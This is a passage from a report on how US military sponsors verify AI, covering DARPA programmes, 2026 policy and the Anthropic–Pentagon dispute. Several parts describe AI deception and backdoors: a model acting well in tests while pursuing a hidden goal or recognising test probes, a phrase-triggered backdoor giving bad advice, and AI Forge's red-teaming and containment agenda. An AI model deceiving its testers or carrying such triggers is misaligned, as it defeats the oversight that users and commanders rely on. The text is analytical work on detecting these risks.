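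SABER is meant to create a red team that attacks machine-learning systems, including uncrewed ground and air vehicles, under realistic conditions. The programme lasts about two years, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, so the programme has had little time to produce results.

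### Rules around a learned part

DARPA began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2018, accepting that engineers could not specify everything a learned component should do. In one project, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the runway's centre line. Other software monitored the network and could slow or stop the aircraft if the estimate seemed unreliable. The engineers then had to specify only that the aircraft must stay on the runway, not what a centre line looks like. This works well on the ground, where stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight needs another safe response.

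Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) followed in fiscal year 2023. Its researchers combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) describes the hypothesis that such hybrids will cope better with unfamiliar situations and provide evidence that people can trust them. It also suggests the programme is probably close to completion.

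If the symbolic part of a weapon has the rule "never fire at a school bus", engineers may be able to prove that the weapon never fires at anything the network has labelled a school bus. The proof doesn't show that the labels are correct. If a sticker makes the network label a bus as a tank, the weapon can fire at the bus without breaking the rule.

A newer programme, CLARA, also combines learning with reasoning, and DARPA was still answering bidders' questions about it in March 2026. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) quotes the programme's definition of assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs. This is close to the definition used for security kernels, but it also requires that people can follow the argument.

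### Guarantees for chatbots

In May 2024 DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to find mathematical guarantees of what generative AI can do. DARPA pointed out that a chatbot may give a completely different answer when somebody slightly rewords a question, so a good score on one set of questions is weak evidence of how well it will answer others.

Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If soldiers ask the same kind of questions, its accuracy in use will probably be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 per cent. But if a fifth of their questions are worded in a way that halves its accuracy, it will answer only 85.5 per cent correctly, and the original test would not reveal the problem.

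AIQ has one group of researchers working on theory and another on evaluation. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced that the company had won a $3.7 million contract to test the theories and build an evaluation toolkit. About a year into the programme, its manager, Patrick Shafto, still saw "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" with current methods. His talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, was to describe progress, but its abstract gives no figures. A guarantee about rewording would also need a precise definition of when two questions mean the same thing, and nobody has that specification either.

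### Measuring a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme, launched in 2022, comes closest of all these programmes to studying alignment. It concerns decisions on which experts disagree and which may have no right answer, unlike the question of whether a photograph shows a tank. Its researchers therefore ask whether an AI decides as a particular trusted person would, and whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI that decides as they do.

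Most of the published work concerns triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams measured two attributes. "Volume of life" is the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic with a high score may treat several moderately wounded soldiers, while one with a low score may use the same supplies on the most badly wounded. "Quality of life" is a preference for patients likely to recover good physical function.

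The researchers gave each participant a series of short problems called probes, which typically presented two casualties and five possible courses of action. They estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve. The curve shows how often a person makes each kind of choice, including the exceptions. In an early trial, the researchers used a single number for each attribute, which gave misleading scores, typically between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even to AI decisions designed to match perfectly.

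They then compared the medic's curve with the AI's using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is easiest to follow with only two choices. Suppose the medic chooses the larger group with probability *p*, and the AI does so with probability *q*. The uncertainty of a two-way choice is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. With *m* as the average of *p* and *q*, the divergence is

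*D* = *H*(*m*) − ½[*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*)].

It is 0 if the two have the same probabilities and 1 if they always make opposite choices. For a medic who chooses the larger group 80 per cent of the time, it works out as follows:

| How often the AI chooses the larger group | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| Never | 0.61 |

In this example the measure compares how often the medic and the AI make each choice, not whether they make it in the same cases. If both choose the larger group 80 per cent of the time but their choices are otherwise unrelated, the divergence will be 0 even though they will disagree in 32 per cent of cases, which a patient would have good reason to care about.

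### Tuning the AI

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of scenarios for tuning AI to make decisions that reflect attributes such as risk aversion. The attributes come from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, and the scenarios offer answers labelled as high or low on an attribute. Researchers can instruct a language model to decide like someone with a high or low score, then count how often it chooses the matching answer.

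*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. A language model without special instructions treats the thief first. When instructed to give high regard to "moral desert", the model treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

Cohn and colleagues also tested a system that looked up earlier decisions made by people with a similar profile and adapted them to the new patient. Kitware, which built AI for the programme, describes a third method in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A language model scores each treatment option against the attributes, and a separate statistical formula makes the final choice. The formula makes it easier to see which priority decided the case, although the scores still come from a language model.

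### Does a match produce trust?

In the first structured experiment, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics the decisions of anonymous decision-makers. The participants did not know that some of these were AI. Their trust was not significantly related to how well a decision-maker matched them on either attribute. The researchers thought about 12 probes per attribute were too few and that the scenarios had been unclear.

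For the next study, the team added scores for how badly each patient was injured. A closer match now predicted more trust and more willingness to delegate, but only for volume of life. The team then developed a different way to score people, by comparing their answers with those of a larger group. If people who score high on an attribute choose a certain option 90 per cent of the time, and people who score low choose it 30 per cent of the time, one such choice triples the odds of a high score relative to a low one. Three such independent choices multiply the odds by 27.

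With the new scoring, the same study showed a connection for both attributes. The method is sensible because it gets more information from each answer. But the team developed it after the old scores had given a weak result for quality of life, so properly confirming the improvement would require new participants.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report a separate evaluation with 64 military medical staff and four attributes:

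- **Merit focus:** how far a person considers patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far a person favours patients connected with their own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how far a person puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- **Search or stay:** whether a person looks for more casualties or continues treating the ones already found.

AI tuned to a target matched it significantly better than untuned AI on all four attributes, and the result held with different language models. The written assessments also predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the attributes reflect more than how people answer questionnaires.

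The correlation between matching and trust was statistically significant but weak, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so matching explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a tuned and an untuned AI, they chose the tuned one 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because a forced choice shows which option people prefer but not how strongly. Participants also could not keep the decision for themselves, so the 85 per cent figure does not show how often they would hand decisions to an AI.

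The British government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a similar trial at two bases in October 2025. Participants learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI. Hiding this helps researchers isolate the effect of shared priorities, but medics might trust the same decisions less if they knew a machine had made them. The announcement, published in March 2026, gives no results.

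In 2023, DARPA planned for the second phase to cover triage after mass casualties, but Kitware describes it as covering cybersecurity, where, for example, shutting down an infected server may protect confidentiality at the expense of availability. Kitware also reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions to AI, up from 60 per cent in the first phase.

That target rewards trust whether or not the AI deserves it. Like the Air Combat Evolution flights, which recorded how often pilots looked outside, the experiments measured how much people relied on a machine. Finding out whether they should have is even harder here, because the researchers deliberately chose cases without an agreed answer. They also measured trust among medical staff but not among patients, who might object to an AI that ranks them by merit or by military unit.

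Some of these priorities could also conflict with the law. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating some wounded soldiers before others. An AI that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could break this rule if an enemy soldier had worse injuries. The British trial reduced this problem because its questions involved patients with comparable injuries, but the thief in *ALIGN* had to wait despite being more seriously hurt.

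### Scoring ethical difficulty

In the Moment takes its values from individuals, while Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) seeks a common standard. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's benchmarks should measure both how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. A drone searching for mines in empty sea might score low for difficulty, and one choosing targets in a crowded town very high. A commander could then approve a system for the first job but not the second.

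DARPA (2024) announced in December 2024 that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. It does not appear to have published any benchmark scores since. The main difficulty will be choosing a standard to score systems against. Researchers can measure whether a system agrees with a panel of officers, but another panel, or the civilians in the town, might judge the same action differently.

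### What the budgets show

Public figures give only a rough idea of how DARPA divides its money among these properties. Some cover whole programmes, others a single year or contract:

| Programme | Property | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| ANSR | Safety of systems with learned parts | $46.6 million, fiscal years 2023 to 2026 |
| GARD | Resistance to deceptive inputs | $10 million requested for fiscal year 2024 |
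| AIQ | Guaranteed capability | $3.7 million, one contract |
| SABER | Resistance of fielded AI to attack | $3.9 million, one contract |
| ASIMOV | Ethical difficulty and readiness | $8 million, one contract |

The ASIMOV figure comes from Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The table allows a direct comparison only for fiscal year 2024, when ANSR had $14 million and GARD had requested $10 million. This comparison is slightly unfair to GARD because the programme was about to finish. The ASIMOV contract was larger than either the AIQ or the SABER contract, so DARPA has evidently spent a substantial amount on ethics, but one contract does not show how large a programme is.

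DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $69 million for applied research on AI and human-machine work in fiscal year 2018, and $262 million for cybersecurity. The 2020 request was $161 million for AI and $259 million for cybersecurity. These totals cover building systems as well as checking them, so they show DARPA's growing interest in AI but not which properties it wanted to verify. Later years are harder to compare because DARPA moved many projects to new budget lines in 2026.

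### Concealed goals and unlawful orders

The "deception" in GARD's name refers to an enemy deceiving an AI. An AI might also deceive the people who use it, for example by behaving well in tests while pursuing a different goal that it acquired in training. None of the nine programmes from Explainable AI to ASIMOV appears to have made this a main subject of its tests. The In the Moment programme's method would be poorly suited to detecting such deception, because a model that recognised the probes could imitate a medic perfectly during the test and behave differently on the battlefield.

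AI Forge is the first DARPA effort described here to address the problem directly. Its agenda, published in June 2026, calls for red teams to "probe for deception and goal drift" and for tests that AI agents cannot game by recognising them. It also calls for containment designed on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA drew up these challenges with two civilian agencies after a January workshop that included eight leading AI companies. The challenges are still requests for research and have not produced results. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* reports that universities could respond to a request for information until 22 June.

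Concealed goals are an obvious danger to a military sponsor because an AI that secretly disobeys could lose a battle, whereas an AI that obeys an unlawful order mainly endangers other people. The AI Forge agenda defines control as getting systems to "reliably execute human intent" and does not mention refusing unlawful orders. ASIMOV's benchmarks could include such refusals, but the programme's public descriptions refer to ethical norms in general.

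A basic test would not be especially hard to design. Researchers could mix lawful orders with clearly unlawful ones, such as firing on shipwrecked sailors, and count how often the system refused each kind. They would need both counts because a system that refused every order would avoid war crimes but be useless to an army. The armed forces would then have to decide how many refusals of lawful orders they could tolerate. Designers of nuclear weapons faced a similar trade-off between ensuring that a weapon always worked when its use was authorised and ensuring that it never detonated otherwise.

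## American rules for military use of frontier AI in 2026

DARPA pays for research on how to test AI, but other officials decide what evidence a system needs before soldiers may use it. In 2026 they had to decide this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The armed forces had written the specification for SAGE, but companies had built frontier models mainly for civilian customers, so the armed forces could only choose among finished products and set conditions for using them.

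### The earlier principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability was the most demanding for engineers, because people had to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that showed it. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They covered governance, soldiers' trust in AI, buying and maintaining AI, setting requirements, cooperation with outsiders and the department's workforce.

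The Pentagon called the resulting approach Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, it was supposed to speed up the adoption of AI as well as keep it lawful and ethical. Neither list contained any numbers. Designers of a "governable" AI had no numerical limit on how often it could fail to switch off, unlike designers of nuclear weapons, who had one for accidental detonations.

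### Thirty days from release to use

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy calls for staff to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes a supplier's ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion in future purchases (Department of War, 2026). One project gives models to three million military and civilian personnel. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, up to and including attacks on targets.

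Thirty days is enough time to put many thousands of automated questions to a model, but it is much less adequate for finding out how people work with it. If testers can run eight realistic trials a day with a military crew, they will complete 240 in 30 days. If every trial succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1.25 per cent. This schedule leaves no time to install the model or correct faults. The crew will also have to learn the new model's weaknesses, which may differ from those of the model it replaces.

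The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials must eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so it can set aside tests required only by Pentagon policy but not those ordered by Congress.

Hegseth's justification was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and soldiers may die because an enemy has better software. But the strategy does not estimate either risk or define alignment. Under it, officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and effects. Those effects could include the consequences of errors, but the strategy does not require anyone to count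 errors.

A test required by law still needs people to carry it out. In 1983 Congress created an office to check independently whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth could not abolish it, but in May 2025 he ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

The strategy also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" clauses into the department's contracts for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid a military use that the law allows.

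### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The new memorandum still contains the government's clearest list of the properties it wants from military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires four of them in every AI system that national security agencies adopt. The table applies each to a model that summarises intelligence reports.

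| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | It never leaves a warning out of a summary of ordinary reports |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still includes the warning when the report is badly translated |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | After further training, it gives priority to reports about submarines |
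| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and results, and correct it when needed | Analysts can see which reports it used and stop it if it goes wrong |

The definition of reliability would have suited Whirlwind, and testers can apply it once somebody has specified the task and the conditions. Robustness is harder to test because its definition does not specify how much performance is enough or how far circumstances may differ from the intended ones.

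Steerability is the hardest of the four to verify. Testers can observe whether a model pursues the chosen objectives in their tests, but the definition refers to the model's internal behaviour. DARPA acknowledged in its AI Forge agenda that current explanations often fail to reveal that behaviour.

The definition also doesn't specify who sets the objectives. If a model's owner can redirect it easily, a thief may be able to do the same, so steerability is valuable to the armed forces only if the model is also secure. The memorandum therefore also requires confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Orange Book had neglected availability, but these agencies plan to depend on AI during a war and need it to keep working.

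The NSA, which had evaluated computers under the Orange Book, had until early October to help produce standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum allows these methods to be classified. If they are, suppliers with clearances may learn what counts as enough evidence of steerability, but most researchers will not.

Other parts of the memorandum forbid agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, or embedding ideological bias in it, and make commanders responsible for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the commitments to civil liberties as lip service. The commitments do bind officials to existing law, but the memorandum defines none of the terms in these prohibitions, so a tester would have little to check a system against.

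### No off switch for the supplier

Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, regardless of a supplier's intentions. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Some of this is fairly easy to check. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its computers, so an agency can run its own copy on computers it controls. To detect unauthorised changes, the agency can compare that copy bit by bit with the version it approved, as the Air Force does with nuclear software.

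This comparison would not reveal a harmful function already in the approved version. A company could train a model to give subtly bad advice whenever a certain phrase appeared, and testers who did not know the phrase would be unlikely to find it by trying prompts. They would face the same problem as engineers who must show that a missile has no hidden way to launch, except that nobody can read the model line by line.

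The memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means". A clause can make sabotage illegal and expensive, but it does not make it impossible. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

A supplier's off switch could also be useful. The company that built a model may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in it, perhaps from its civilian customers. Without a switch, the company can only warn the government and wait. The memorandum nevertheless gives priority to ensuring that the system always works when the armed forces want it.

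### Autonomous weapons and human control

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. It requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that developers test them realistically.

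The directive allows autonomous weapons, though it is often mistaken for a ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the previous version neither prohibited these weapons nor required a "human in the loop". It required developers to get approval from senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits.

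NSPM-11 ordered another revision by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. The new version was to respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's policy on assurance. It was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which called for clearer definitions because people use "autonomous weapon" for systems with very different amounts of human supervision. The revision does not appear to have been published since, though the Pentagon may have finished it without announcing it. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

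The directive's testing requirements are policy rather than statute, so the January strategy, read literally, would let the Barrier Removal Board waive them. There is no public evidence that the board has done so.

The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quoted China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

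These statements would be difficult to verify even if both governments signed them. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds and one who studies the evidence for an hour are both involved in the decision. An inspector could not tell from the weapon how long the officer using it would spend reviewing a target.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The June memorandum's ban on suppliers' off switches closely matches a fear the Pentagon had expressed about Anthropic three months earlier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

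The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

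In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument was about verification, because Anthropic was warning its customer that the product lacked a property the customer might rely on. The second was about whether a lawful use can still be wrong.

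The Pentagon answered that the government decides how to use its weapons within the law. WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was so, the two sides disagreed less about what the armed forces should do than about whether a supplier could prohibit particular uses of its product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

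Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

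Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still negotiating, and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

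### What the government feared from the model

Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Much of this did not hold up in court. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed copy of Claude cannot change by itself and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. An update is a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approval. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on its distrust of the company, which it attributed partly to Anthropic's public criticism.

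The government's lawyers made a better argument about testing when they told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is correct for hidden behaviour, which a model may show only in rare circumstances, but the same is true of models from Anthropic's competitors. If nobody can verify that a model is free of sabotage, the Pentagon has to trust its developer, and a supplier that states its objections openly is not obviously less trustworthy than one that has none or keeps them private.

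The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, put the argument differently in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contending that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage it. That is a good reason for a rule covering every supplier, such as the one in NSPM-11, but a weaker reason for punishing one company, particularly one that had no such power over the copies already in use.

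### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her calling it an "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make a company a potential saboteur. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before imposing them. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another supplier.

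The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised.

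The rulings can coexist because they apply different statutes, but the judges also required different amounts of evidence. Lin looked for a specific reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The majority in Washington thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That approach gives the Pentagon more room to exclude a supplier on suspicion when it can verify less about the supplier's model.

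Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported that Michael insisted after the California ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September officials expected to move all their classified AI work to other models by October. The original order's deadline was about a month earlier. Meanwhile, other officials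 were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The California ruling cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's October report provides some evidence of how the armed forces applied their earlier principles. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across the department. The auditors surveyed ten of its components, such as military services and defence agencies, and asked each about one selected project. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) states that the projects included weapons that recognise targets and weapons that see through camouflage.

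EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials for four projects said none of their requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and that officials for three projects were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The auditors also relied on officials' descriptions of their own projects. A project can have sensible tests without mentioning the tenets, so the first result does not prove that those four systems were unsafe. The answers about monitoring are more worrying because NSPM-11 requires every system to be controllable, which includes the ability to monitor its results. Officials cannot show that a project meets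 this requirement if they do not know whether anyone will monitor those results.

A lack of staff may be part of the explanation. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office responsible for overseeing Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address this shortage and set clear roles and a regular meeting schedule for the group meant to resolve disagreements about Responsible AI. These modest changes would not by themselves produce any new tests. But with so few people, the office would have struggled to review 378 uses of AI even before Hegseth ordered the department to move faster.

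### Truthfulness and neutrality in contracts

The Pentagon has given its buyers more detailed instructions about political bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A Pentagon memorandum of 20 October 2026 explains how to put these principles into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memorandum's three templates. One helps officials decide how much information to demand, another lists the documents bidders are to supply, and the third contains wording for the contract itself. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but officials may adapt the templates to the risks of each purchase.

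Under the first principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This is useful to an army because an intelligence analyst needs to know whether a model has good evidence that a convoy is carrying missiles or is only guessing. Testers can also measure how well a model does this by asking questions with known answers and checking whether about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right.

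Neutrality is harder to specify. The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements, unless a user has asked for them or can readily see them. Testers can compare a model's answers to questions from the left and the right, but they have to decide which questions to ask and which answers count as balanced. Answers that lean one way do not show that the developer intended the bias. This may be why the guidance relies on documents from suppliers. A company that builds its own models can describe how it trained them, but a reseller may know little, and the Pentagon accepts that the amount of information will vary.

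Both principles came from the White House's worry about what it calls "woke AI", not from a military failure like those that led to checks on nuclear weapons and missile warnings. Pentagon buyers must now ask about that concern both when choosing a model to draft letters and when choosing one to help plan an attack.

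## What other sponsors verified and what the comparison shows

Companies, aviation agencies and railways often feared different things than the armed forces did. Comparing the properties each group paid to check can therefore help show whether sponsors' fears influenced what got verified more than ease of verification did.

### Payments and separated duties

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that earlier computer security research had favoured confidentiality because the defence establishment needed it, and had neglected the integrity that commercial users needed. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, they proposed a policy based on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

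A well-formed transaction changes the records only through an approved program that keeps them consistent. Suppose a company owes a supplier $5,000. The payment program reduces both the company's cash and its debts by $5,000, so the books still balance. Nobody may edit either figure directly.

A company's books can balance even when they record a fraud, such as a clerk's payment for desks that never arrived. Under separation of duties, one employee orders the desks, another confirms the delivery, and a third approves payment after checking the invoice against the order and the delivery record. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records, and blocks everything else. It also logs each step so an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

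The Bell–LaPadula rules, which stop secrets from flowing to people without clearance, would do little for this company:

| Attempt | Bell–LaPadula | Clark–Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes $5,000 to $50,000 in the ledger by hand | Allowed if the clerk and the ledger have the same level | Forbidden |
| The employee who ordered the desks also confirms the delivery | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A program copies a secret price list into a public file | Forbidden | Not covered |
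| All three employees conspire to pay for missing desks | Allowed | Allowed |

The mathematics behind the two models is similar. If the books start out valid, and every approved program has been shown to keep them valid, they will be valid after any number of transactions. Bell and LaPadula's theorem has the same form. Ease of proof therefore cannot explain why military-funded researchers spent 15 years on secrecy and much less time on integrity.

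The two models also address different threats. Bell and LaPadula mainly guarded against hostile programs and people without clearance. Clark and Wilson guarded against employees authorized to use the system, because they can most easily steal from a company.

But businesses did not pay for proofs of integrity either. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that civilian agencies and companies did not think their enemies were as capable as the military's, and were content with the modest evidence that the Orange Book's C classes required. One product that the financial industry trusted did not even qualify for C1, and it also broke some of Clark and Wilson's rules.

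### A flight computer that survives its own faults

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by being less stable. A computer would have to adjust the controls continuously, and if it failed, the pilots might be unable to fly the aircraft. NASA paid SRI International to design such a computer, called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Its chance of failure had to be below one in a billion per hour on a ten-hour flight. As with the limit on accidental detonations, testing could not confirm this figure, because that would have taken about 340,000 years of operation without a failure.

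SIFT ran each important task on several processors, which compared their results by voting. Every processor counted the votes itself, so that the system didn't depend on a single vote-counter, the weak point von Neumann had identified.

This created a new problem, because a faulty processor can send different values to different processors. Suppose processor A reads an altitude sensor, then sends 10,000 feet to B and 2,000 feet to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, B has one report of each. B would have the same two reports if A were working correctly and C were passing on a false value, so B cannot determine which of them is faulty.

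Adding a fourth processor, D, solves the problem. If the faulty processor, A, sends 10,000 to B and C but 2,000 to D, and those three share what they received, each has two reports of 10,000 and one of 2,000, so they all choose 10,000. That figure may be wrong, but the healthy processors agree and can continue working together. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport of SRI proved that surviving *m* faults of this kind requires at least 3*m* + 1 processors.

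"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) describes the problem of getting computers to agree when some are faulty, using the analogy of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The paper acknowledges support from NASA, the Army's missile defence command and the Army Research Office. SIFT is a civilian case, but the military helped fund related research.

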